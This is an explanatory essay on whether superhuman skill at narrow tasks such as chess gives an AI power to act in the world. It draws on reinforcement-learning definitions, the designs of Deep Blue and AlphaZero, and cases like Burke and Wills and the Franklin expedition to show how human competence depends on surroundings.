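# Does narrow skill keep an AI from acting in the world, and what does human dependence on surroundings show?

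## What do "narrow", "general" and "able to act in the world" mean?

A chess engine is a computer program that plays chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the strongest engines now beat every human player. Stockfish, one of the best, has a rating of about 3700 on the Elo scale, which players use to compare strength; the human record is 2882, according to the forum post *generalisation isn't actually that important*. Engine and human ratings come from different pools of games, so the 800-point gap is approximate. At face value, it means the best human on record would score about one point in a hundred games.

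Stockfish also cannot play draughts, book a train ticket or detect a fire. Some people take this to show more generally that a program can be superhuman at a task and have no power to act in the world. An article on the commentary site Mind Matters (2021) recounts how AlphaGo and its successors mastered the board game Go, then discusses whether AI can therefore "take over and run everything". In answer, it quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, for instance, both players can always see all the pieces.

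A common reply is that humans depend on their surroundings too. A person alone in the open sea can do very little, however clever she is. Humans get most things done in surroundings that suit them, most of which other humans built. If this dependence does not stop a person from being able to act in the world, it should not disqualify a machine. This argument is the human-dependence reply. It relies on the fact of environmental dependence, which means that a system's ability falls when particular features of its surroundings go away.

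"Narrow", "general" and "act in the world" each cover several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Both sides use these terms as if their meanings were obvious.

### The loop between agent and environment

The plainest description of acting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, the agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a new state and a number, the reward. Then it picks again. The result is a sequence

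$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \dots$$

where S stands for a state, A for an action and R for a reward. The environment enters the mathematics as a single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$: the probability that the agent finds itself in state $s'$ with reward $r$, given that it took action $a$ in state $s$. The agent chooses $a$. It has no say over $p$.

In chess, the state is the position on the board, along with a few details such as whether a player may still castle. The action is one legal move, and there are 20 to choose from at the start of the game. The environment includes the rules and the opponent, who replies before the engine receives its next position. The engine looks ahead through possible continuations and returns only the move it scores highest.

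The rewards define the agent's goal, which is to get the largest expected total. For chess, the natural rewards, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Sutton and Barto warn against also rewarding captures, because a program might then learn to collect pieces and lose the game.

An interface is the fixed set of inputs that a system can receive and actions that it can take. A chess engine's interface has no input for the opponent's facial expression and no action for offering a draw with a gesture. A thermostat's interface consists of a temperature sensor and a switch. The *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that even a thermostat has an interface with the world, whereas a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots,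 has none until a person or other software connects it.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is less clear than it looks. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. By that rule, a robot's motors belong to its environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. In an exercise, they suggest that a driver's actions could be defined as pressing the pedals, applying torque to the tyres, twitching muscles or choosing where to go, and ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. The question of what an agent can do therefore has no definite answer until someone fixes the boundary. If the agent is just a human brain, for example, it sends out nerve signals and the body does everything else.

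### Narrow and general

When people call a chess engine narrow, they may mean that its interface is small, that its range of skill is small, or that it cannot learn anything new. The engine fits all three descriptions, so they are easy to confuse.

An agent can have many abilities even when it acts through a small interface. A grandmaster playing on a chess website has the same options there as a chess engine, since both receive a position and return a legal move. We wouldn't call her narrow, because she can also do other things, such as cook dinner. Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence also uses a small interface. The judge and the contestants exchange only typed text, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry notes, the judge can ask about anything and so can probe background knowledge and reasoning.

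A small range of skill is a separate limitation that a bigger interface does not remove. The same entry describes the typical successes of older AI as isolated abilities in restricted domains, or "microworlds". MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood-borne bacterial infections at close to expert level and could do nothing else. Stockfish with a camera and a robot arm would still be good only at chess. Even to play chess with the arm, it would need new software to turn camera images into board positions and chess moves into motor commands.

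That leaves learning, which Chollet (2019) treats as central in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that could have gone into many other skills, so strong play is good evidence of general intelligence in a human. A program may play well because of its programmers' work, or because it trained more than any human could, and then the same play is much weaker evidence. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) similarly describes narrow AI as systems that a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure before they work well again after a small change in context or specification.

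"Cannot learn" needs a qualification. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved with experience until it outplayed Samuel. Mind Matters recounts that AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Both programs learned a lot, but only about one game, and neither could take up a second unaided. A newborn baby is nearly the reverse, with rich senses, hardly any skills and an enormous capacity to acquire them.

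A "narrow system" usually means one limited in both skill and learning. It is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and cannot learn others by itself. Its opposite is general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions from the literature into one sentence, which Chollet quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and have proposed formal measures that set it differently. *Generative AI vs. AGI* treats generality as a matter of degree. On this view, humans had more of it than the programs of 2023 but probably fall well short of the maximum, and unlimited generality is likely impossible for anything with realistic resources.

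### Acting in the world

In its weakest sense, "acting in the world" means having some effect outside the system. This standard is very easy to meet. A thermostat warms a house, and a rock rolling down a hill flattens the grass. A chess engine moves a piece only if a person or another program carries out the move, but engines have changed how professionals prepare their openings, even though no engine had that as a goal.

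In a stronger sense, acting in the world means pursuing a goal as circumstances change. Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a test for this, based on whether a system would behave differently if the consequences of its actions changed and it had suitable information about the change. Humans usually would if told. An installed thermostat would not. If an electrician rewired the heater switch to start a cooling unit, the thermostat would still turn it on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so on this account the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the installed device alone is not. The same goes for many programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program generally doesn't once its developers freeze it.

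A thermostat copes with some changes, such as a frost or an open window. A chess engine copes with any legal reply, including ones that no player has tried before, but fails if the rules change so that knights move like bishops. So anyone who claims that a system can keep to its goal when things change needs to say which changes they mean. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take this point further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A fixed rule that maps each input to an output looks adaptive to an observer who counts any difference in output, and rigid to one who notices that the same input always produces the same response. Abel and colleagues argue that neither observer is mistaken. The ability most at issue in the dispute about chess engines is real-world agency, which means bringing about chosen results outside a game or simulation, including when circumstances change. This definition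 is also vague about which changes count.

The most demanding meaning of "able to act in the world" is keeping oneself going without help. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde base their definition of agency on self-maintenance in *Defining Agency* (2009). They argue that a genuine agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity, is an active source of its exchanges with them, and regulates those exchanges by norms that come from its own need to continue. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten warmed by its mother is not an agent in that exchange, because the mother does the warming. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease are not actions either, because they start in her body but are not regulated by any norm of her own. Robots do poorly by this definition, because an observer or designer usually decides what belongs to the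 robot and what counts as success. The definition does not require life, however, so other self-sustaining organisations could qualify.

"Without help" is easy to misread, since the bacterium has to get its sugar from its surroundings. Under the definition, an agent must depend on conditions in its environment, and its behaviour need only contribute to keeping it in existence. Self-maintenance in this sense therefore doesn't mean independence from surroundings, which no organism has.

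A robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* falls somewhere in between. It collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. When the battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A good policy will keep the robot running most of the time, in a building that has a charging station, a supply of cans and someone to rescue it.

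### Thermostat, chess engine, dog and person

Four familiar cases show how far these meanings come apart.

| | Interface | Range of skill | Learns new skills | Effect outside itself | Keeps to a goal when things change | Keeps itself going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One sensor, one switch | One task | No | Direct | Through weather, but not through rewiring | No |
| Chess engine | A position in, a move out | One game | No | Only if someone or something carries out the move | Through any legal reply, but not outside the game | No |
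| Dog | Senses, legs, jaws | Many everyday tasks | Yes, within limits | Direct | In many settings | Partly; most pets eat what people give them |
| Person | Senses, hands, speech | Very many | Yes | Direct | In a very wide range of settings | In suitable surroundings, usually with other people |

The order of the four depends on the column. The engine's one skill is far more intricate than the thermostat's, but the thermostat heats a real room while the engine cannot move a physical chess piece. The dog cannot play chess, but *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews research showing that dogs respond to human gestures and to parts of language, and can solve means-to-an-end tasks and spatial puzzles. A row for the bacterium would show a tiny repertoire of behaviour in the left-hand columns but a clear yes in the last one.

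Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some definitions in AI include it, but adopts a stricter one that requires deliberation with a model of the world. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum because all it does with its setpoint is compare the current temperature against it. Abel and colleagues would expect this disagreement, because in their view whether something is an agent depends on the observer's choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Philosophers have also taken deliberate human action as the model case, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler, as Pacherie observes in *Agency* (2026). For the dispute about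 chess engines, a lenient definition is the most useful: an agent is a system that receives inputs from its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. This includes both the thermostat and the engine, so the argument can be about what they are able to do.

The table's last entry for the person mentions suitable surroundings. They are suitable largely because of the built environment: the tools, buildings, institutions, writing and trained people that earlier human work has produced. Pothos and Widdows borrow the phrase "community of knowledge" for part of this, the many contributions by other people that support even simple activities and that most of us know almost nothing about.

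Embodiment means having a body that can sense and move things. The term is also used for the view that intelligence requires such a body. Pothos and Widdows count embodiment among four ingredients that, together with language, underlie the greatest human achievements. The person in the open sea still has her body and everything she has learned, but she has lost nearly all of the built environment. The chess engine has no such body. It runs on hardware that people manufactured and electricity that people supply, and it plays a game that people invented.

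## Why can a chess engine do nothing but play chess, and what follows?

A chess engine can only play chess because its inputs, its outputs and most of its calculations are about chess. To choose a move, it uses the rules of chess and a score that has no meaning outside the game. But some of its methods are useful elsewhere.

### How an engine picks a move

The engine starts from a representation of the position. A simple one marks each of the 64 squares as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, six white and six black. A few more numbers record details such as whose turn it is.

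The program generates the legal moves from this. The rules fix which position each move leads to, so the program can compute the consequences without a physical board. Deep Blue's engineers built move generation into its chips as an 8-by-8 array of circuits, which Campbell, Hoane and Hsu call "a silicon chessboard" (*Deep Blue*, 2001).

The program then searches ahead through replies, replies to those replies, and so on. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side give about 1.5 million continuations, and three give nearly two billion. The search usually has to stop long before the end of the game, so the program has to estimate who is winning.

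This estimate is the evaluation. In the 2016 version of Stockfish, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe in detail, it was a weighted sum:

$$v(s, w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists features of position $s$, such as extra pieces or an exposed king, and $w$ lists the weight given to each feature. If White is a knight ahead (worth 3) but has an exposed king (worth −0.5), the score is 2.5.

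To turn scores into a choice, the engine assumes that its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for it. Suppose White is considering two moves. After move A, Black's replies lead to scores of +3 or −1 for White. After move B, they lead to +1 or 0. Move A offers the best possible outcome, but Black won't allow it, so the engine plays B. In symbols, it picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_b v(s_{ab})$$

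where $s_{ab}$ is the position after White's move $a$ and Black's reply $b$. A deeper search alternates the maximum and minimum more times. Engines also save work by skipping lines that cannot change the answer. If the engine has already worked out that B guarantees 0, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning.

Deep Blue did all this with 480 chess chips, which together examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov. Its evaluation recognised about 8,000 features, most of which people had designed and weighted by hand. The value of a rook, for instance, depended partly on which pawns stood in the same column and whether they might soon move out of the way by capturing. Campbell and colleagues report that accounting for these possible captures was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

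People also supplied much of the rest of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, and none of that work would have helped it play draughts. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and the program could draw on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. After the 1996 loss to Kasparov, the team spent most of its time improving how the program evaluated positions, and Deep Blue won the rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5.

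### AlphaZero learned three games with three networks

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned its own evaluation. In place of the weighted sum it has a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written $\theta$:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The network takes a position $s$ and returns a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the game's result, $v$. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

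The program improves by playing against itself. Before each training move it runs 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet tried much. How often the simulations choose each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it takes the consequences into account. When the game ends, the rules supply the result $z$ (+1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

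$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third penalises extreme parameter values. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

For chess, the cycle ran for nine hours, and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated 44 million games. AlphaZero then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. It examined only 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Stockfish's developers have since added their own neural network and kept the fast search. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

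DeepMind applied the same algorithm, AlphaZero, with almost identical settings, to Go and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat a champion program at shogi and an earlier DeepMind program at Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

Silver and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, the shogi network among 11,259 and the Go network among 362. The chess network has no output for placing a Go stone, and even if someone added one, its training would not help it decide where to put the stone. People who say that "AlphaZero can play three games" are therefore describing the learning method, which is broader than any player it produces.

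Fortune (2020) reported that DeepMind's successor program, MuZero, learned chess, Go, shogi and a set of Atari video games without being given the rules. But this kind of learning fails at some surprisingly simple games. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and a short calculation gives the perfect move. The AlphaZero-style program in *Impartial Games* (2022) became proficient only with fewer than 10 heaps, although it had been expected to manage 50 or more.

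A network can in principle learn more than one game. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes IMPALA, a DeepMind system that learned dozens of video games and seemed to get better at some by playing others. A language model can draft a letter and also play chess, though usually much worse than an engine. But specialised systems are hard to beat at the game they were built for. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), general-purpose strategies for the board game Hex scored zero against KataHex, a specialised engine, however much search they used. Anyone who only wants strong chess therefore has good reason to build a narrow system.

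### Asking a chess engine to leave the room

Suppose an engineer connects AlphaZero's chess network to a wheeled robot with an arm, a camera and a microphone. If someone asks the robot to leave the room, it will stay where it is, because the network has no input for speech or pictures. If the engineer forces the camera's signal into the format of a chess position, the network will still return probabilities for chess moves.

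| | What the chess engine has | What leaving the room takes | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A chess position | Sights, sounds and readings from the wheels and arm | Wiring delivers the signals, but recognising a door or a request takes further software, usually trained |
| Actions | Encoded chess moves | Turning wheels, gripping and pulling a handle | Wiring carries the commands, but combining them into useful movements takes programming or learning |
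| Model of what happens next | The exact rules of chess | Predictions of what the robot will bump into and how the door will move | Programming, if someone has mapped the room; learning, if the room is unfamiliar |
| Goal | Winning the game | Being on the far side of the door | A person can define it and a position sensor can check it, but judging progress may take learning |

Wiring alone closes only the simplest parts of these gaps. How much the system must learn depends on how much an engineer knows about the room beforehand. If she has an accurate floor plan, she can divide the floor into squares, define a move as rolling to a neighbouring square, and count reaching the doorway as a win. An ordinary search program will then find a route without any learning. This turns the room into a board game, and the program works only while the real room matches the board.

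Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, uses a similar example. When a fire alarm goes off in his flat, he thinks of the door, the hall and the stairs. A robot that planned one movement at a time might spend enormous effort deciding which foot to move first. In an unfamiliar building, it could not even plan a complete path because it wouldn't know where the obstacles were. AlphaZero's search relies on a model that computes exactly what comes next, and Stein argues that more computing power alone would not make up for lacking one.

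Stein and his colleagues gave a simulated robot a more abstract model. Each boundary between explored and unexplored space counted as one possible action, which either led to the goal or did not. Machine learning supplied the probability of success, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's chose the order in which to try the boundaries. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose exploring an office costs 10 metres of travel and has a 5% chance of leading out, while exploring a corridor costs 20 metres and has an 80% chance. Ignoring what happens if both fail, the expected costs are

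$$\text{office first: } 10 + 0.95 \times 20 = 29, \qquad \text{corridor first: } 20 + 0.2 \times 10 = 22$$

The robot should try the corridor, even though the office is closer. A simulated robot that used learned probabilities avoided most dead-end rooms and reached its destination much faster than one that treated all unknown space as empty.

So a program can search ahead in a building as it does in chess, once it has a suitable model. But that model doesn't carry over to other tasks. Stein says his model would be useless if someone told the robot to clean the dishes, and he leaves open how a machine could develop new abstractions for itself. In his system, people had already decided what would count as an action.

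Training by trial and error is also much slower with a real robot. If each attempt to leave a room took one minute, 44 million attempts would take about 84 years. Leaving a room should need far less practice than mastering chess, and a simulator could speed it up, but simulators leave things out. Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher, told Quanta Magazine that they could teach a robot arm basic physics but missed the details of touch needed to screw on a bottle cap.

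### The objection in premises

The argument that success at chess does not lead to success in the world appears in Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* and, more strongly, in Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* Both draw on the writer George Gilder, who says that in games "the map is the territory". A chess position on a screen leaves out nothing that matters to the game, whereas a street map leaves out the cyclist who is about to turn. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

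1. Chess engines beat every human at chess.
2. They can do this because chess is closed: the players see everything relevant, fixed rules determine what each move does, and the rules define winning.
3. The world outside games is open: information is missing, actions have uncertain results, and people may disagree about what counts as success.
4. Skill that relies on a closed setting does not carry over to an open one.
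5. Therefore, skill at chess gives a machine no power to act in the world.

The second premise describes chess correctly, but machines can succeed without all of those features. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but in 2017 a program called Libratus finished 20 days of poker against four professionals $1.7 million ahead. In early 2018, Quanta Magazine reported that AI still could not beat top humans at StarCraft II, a video game that hides most of the map. The second Mind Matters article lists StarCraft II among the games that AI has since conquered. An accurate simulator and a clear score seem to matter more than full information.

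Some problems outside games have similar advantages. Quanta suggested protein folding, the task of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape, because chemists know the rules fairly well but face too many possible shapes to check. Three years later, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) listed protein folding among the major advances of deep neural networks. Closed problems therefore occur in the real world as well as in games, although DeepMind's protein-folding program learned mainly from known structures and did not play against itself.

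The fourth premise holds well for the chess network itself, but it is too strong if "skill" includes the methods behind the skill, since Stein's robot used the same general kind of search. The conclusion is also ambiguous. It may mean that this engine cannot act, that success at games is weak evidence of progress towards general ability, or that intelligence in itself gives no power to act.

The conclusion is correct about Deep Blue if it means that the engine could not act in the world, since it needed a person to move its pieces. Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, suggest viewing the match as Kasparov against a human who used Deep Blue to choose his moves. They call the machine a tool with no agenda of its own, and point out that nobody criticises a cheese grater for being bad at making omelettes. Deep Blue could not leave the room because IBM did not set out to build a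 machine that could, and a different design might do better.

### Are games evidence of progress towards general ability?

Mitchell gives the best-known argument that success on narrow tasks is poor evidence of progress towards general AI. The first of four fallacies she identifies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a specific task brings the field closer to general AI. She cites people who described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell and Hubert Dreyfus both see the obstacle as common sense, which includes everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people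 and the ability to use it in new situations.

The comparison suits Deep Blue. Let $E$ be the event that a machine beats the world chess champion, and $H$ the hypothesis that machines with general ability are close. How strongly $E$ supports $H$ depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

A team with fast chips, grandmaster advice and 8,000 chess features might well win whether or not general ability is close. Deep Blue's victory was therefore about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about how close general ability is. Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it leads to the same conclusion, because so much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from its builders.

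AlphaZero is somewhat better evidence, since its method worked on three games without redesign. It counts in favour of methods that learn a task from practice. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that have no simulator, and it provides no direct evidence about common sense.

GPT-3 is the weakest of Mitchell's examples. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with little. But he thinks GPT-3's few-shot learning makes it misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. Unlike a chess engine, GPT-3 could often attempt a new task after seeing a handful of examples in its input, without further training.

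Ngo's example counters the broad form of Mitchell's claim, because training on a narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, did produce wider abilities. The much wider range of work that GPT-3's successors now do supports him. But his example doesn't show that Deep Blue was a step toward general intelligence. Ngo also notes that Mitchell discusses the fallacy only briefly, which makes it hard to evaluate, and she gives no test for telling real progress toward general intelligence from progress that only looks like it. One reasonable test is whether the system, or at least its method, can take on new tasks without people redesigning it. Neither Deep Blue nor its method passes, AlphaZero's method passes within a family of games, and GPT-3 itself passes to some extent.

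### Does intelligence give any power to act?

A chess engine is poor evidence for the most ambitious conclusion, that no amount of intelligence would give a machine power in the world. Drew McDermott's assessment of Deep Blue helps explain why.

In 1996, the computer scientist McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best human chess players. His article *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), written just after Deep Blue's victory, calls the machine unintelligent because it is so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. He then settles on calling it a "little bit" intelligent, since it had a great deal of knowledge about a tiny area.

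If intelligence means breadth, as McDermott thinks, Deep Blue had very little, so its inability to do anything but play chess can't show what a large amount of intelligence would do. If intelligence means skill at a difficult mental task, Deep Blue had plenty, and it shows that such skill need not bring any power beyond the task. But that leaves open what a broader mind could do, and using Deep Blue to argue that such a mind would also lack power means switching from the second meaning of intelligence to the first.

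The second Mind Matters article also makes an argument that does not depend on this shift. It claims that computers only calculate, that success in the real world mostly depends on creativity and coping with ambiguity, and that more calculation never produces either. As evidence, it cites Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and later failed in clinical medicine. Watson's failure shows that one system's skill did not transfer, but it does not show that no calculation could do the job.

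Commentators had said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of positions. McDermott replies in his essay that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into smaller operations that are not intelligent, as presumably happens with neurons in the brain. Suppose a grandmaster's insight comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others she has studied. She isn't aware of the comparisons, so the right move seems to come to her. If a computer made the same comparisons, people would see every laborious step and call the process blind. McDermott's reply removes one reason for ruling out creative machines, namely that each step looks mechanical, though it doesn't prove that machines can be creative.

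It is still true that intelligence brings no power to act if nothing connects it to the world, and that even a connected system needs a usable model of what its actions will do. McDermott expected the computing power behind Deep Blue to drive sensors, wheels and grippers as well, and thought that computers might seem alive before they seemed intelligent. Studying a chess engine can't show how much a broad intelligence could do with such connections, or how much help it would need from its surroundings, and the best-studied evidence on these questions comes from humans.

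## How much does human competence depend on surroundings that people have made?

People lose much of their competence away from surroundings that other people made, but the loss varies by ability. Surviving in an unfamiliar place mostly takes knowledge that someone else already has. Skilled work goes faster when the materials are in a familiar order. A child who grows up without human company may never develop abilities, such as language, that an adult castaway keeps.

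### Explorers who starved where other people lived

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) asks how humans can live in an immense range of habitats with few genetic adaptations to any particular one. He doubts that they are clever enough to work out how to live wherever they go, partly because of what happened to European explorers stranded in places where other people had lived for centuries.

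In 1860, Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills set out to cross Australia from south to north. They left part of their expedition at Cooper Creek, a string of water holes in the desert, and went on to the north coast with John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached Cooper Creek in April 1861, hours after their companions had given up waiting and left. They tried to walk to a police station near Mount Hopeless, but ran short of water and returned to the creek.

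The Yandruwandha people lived there on fish and, in dry times, on nardoo, a small fern with hard spore cases. Philip Clarke's chapter in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023) describes how people in this region caught fish overnight by staking a fine net across a water hole, and left their heavy grindstones at each seasonal camp. After rain they moved out into the desert, and in droughts they retreated to the creek. In the worst droughts, they relied on older people's memories to predict where they would find food and water.

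Henrich notes that the explorers could not fish or hunt. They enjoyed the nardoo cakes the Yandruwandha gave them but did not know what plant the flour came from, and Wills went looking for a tree. On 17 May, King noticed nardoo spore cases lying on a flat, and Wills wrote in his journal that they could now support themselves. They gathered and pounded nardoo for weeks. It satisfied their appetites, but they grew weaker. Wills made his last journal entries at the end of June, and he and Burke died soon afterwards.

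Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* attributes the explorers' deaths to malnutrition, hastened by beriberi, a disease caused by B1 deficiency. The Yandruwandha avoided beriberi by preparing the plant carefully. It is less clear which step the explorers missed. Clarke lists pounding, sluicing with water and baking, but an 1894 account he quotes describes making dough directly from the pounded flour. The Yandruwandha also ate fish with their nardoo, while the explorers had little else to eat and were already exhausted.

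After the deaths, King joined a Yandruwandha band. Women gave him nardoo every day, men sometimes gave him fish, and he shot birds for them in return. A relief party found him in September, but he never fully recovered and died at 33. Two other men from the expedition had got lost farther south the previous year. Dick, their Aboriginal guide, took them to local people, and they lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour until he brought help. So Europeans could survive in this country, even on nardoo, when people who knew the land and the plant helped them.

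Burke could have had such help, but for a long time he was reluctant to accept it. Once, when people offered fish, he angrily refused and ordered King to fire his revolver. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* also attributes the party's lack of food to poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. The deaths are therefore weak evidence about what a sensible, well-fed person could have worked out alone. King's survival is better evidence of how much local knowledge mattered, because he was the same man at the same creek before and after local people helped him.

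Sir John Franklin sailed from England in 1845 to find a sea route through the Arctic north of Canada, with a large library and food for three years. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* (Swanston, Varney and colleagues, 2018) puts the expedition at 129 men after five went home from Greenland. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in September 1846. By April 1848, 24 men had died, including Franklin. The other 105 left the ships and walked south, and all of them died.

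The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes what living there required. In winter, for example, people in the region hunted seals at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the sea ice. A hunter opened the icy cover of a hole, smelled whether a seal still used it, and probed the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covered most of the hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and waited motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck with a harpoon whose head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line in his hands. He could stand still at −30 °C only because he wore the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness.

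Boyd and colleagues argue that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to learn, but never acquired these skills. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog team. His expedition survived both winters and became the first to sail the whole route that Franklin had been looking for.

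Researchers still dispute what killed Franklin's men. Boyd and colleagues name starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from tinned food. Swanston and colleagues examined the men's remains and concluded that lead did not play a pivotal role. They found no consistent sharp rise in lead near the time of death, and a comparison with remains from Antigua did not suggest that the men's exposure was unusual for the period. David Cooper, a member of the team, cautioned in the University of Saskatchewan's *Researchers provide new insights into fate of Franklin Expedition* that the men may still have had high levels of lead. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists botulism as another theory. The review treats the men's cannibalism as food ran out as beyond doubt, because the bones show cuts and the polish that comes from boiling in a pot.

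Hunger is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. But Amundsen's success is hard to compare with the Franklin expedition's failure, because he had six companions to feed and Franklin's successor had 104. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animals, yet in the same article they describe the region as harsh and unproductive even by Arctic standards, and say that the groups living there were small. A hundred skilled Netsilik hunters in one place might have gone hungry too.

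The Arctic and the Australian desert are hard places for any newcomer, but newcomers have also failed to feed themselves in rainforest, which might seem easier because monkeys manage there. In 1854, 27 Americans under Isaac Strain ran out of food in the forests of Panama, where the Cuna people lived. When their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement, and they poisoned themselves by eating plants and animals they mistook for food. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Because these stories were selected as disasters, we can't tell from them how often newcomers fail, but they show that intelligent, motivated adults can starve beside food that other people know how to get.

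### Skill in familiar arrangements

Some of the best measurements of how skill depends on familiar surroundings come from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, who then tried to rebuild it from memory. With positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed roughly 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three placed only three or four correctly.

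The master therefore did not have a much better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that the master sees familiar groups of pieces as single items. A king tucked behind three pawns is four items to a beginner but one to the master. Random positions break up most of these groups.

In 1996, Simon and Fernand Gobet reviewed about a dozen later experiments and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even with random positions. A master knows so many patterns that a few turn up by chance. The original experiment had only three players, too few to reveal this advantage. Many people retell its result as "the expert's advantage disappears", which is too strong.

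This is a pure case of dependence on surroundings, because the experimenters changed only the arrangement of the pieces. But it doesn't show that the arrangement has to be man-made. A birdwatcher's ability to recognise birds by their silhouettes probably depends on the regular shapes of birds in much the same way. The dependence is also partial. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, players can't use their memorised openings, but those who are strong at ordinary chess still tend to win.

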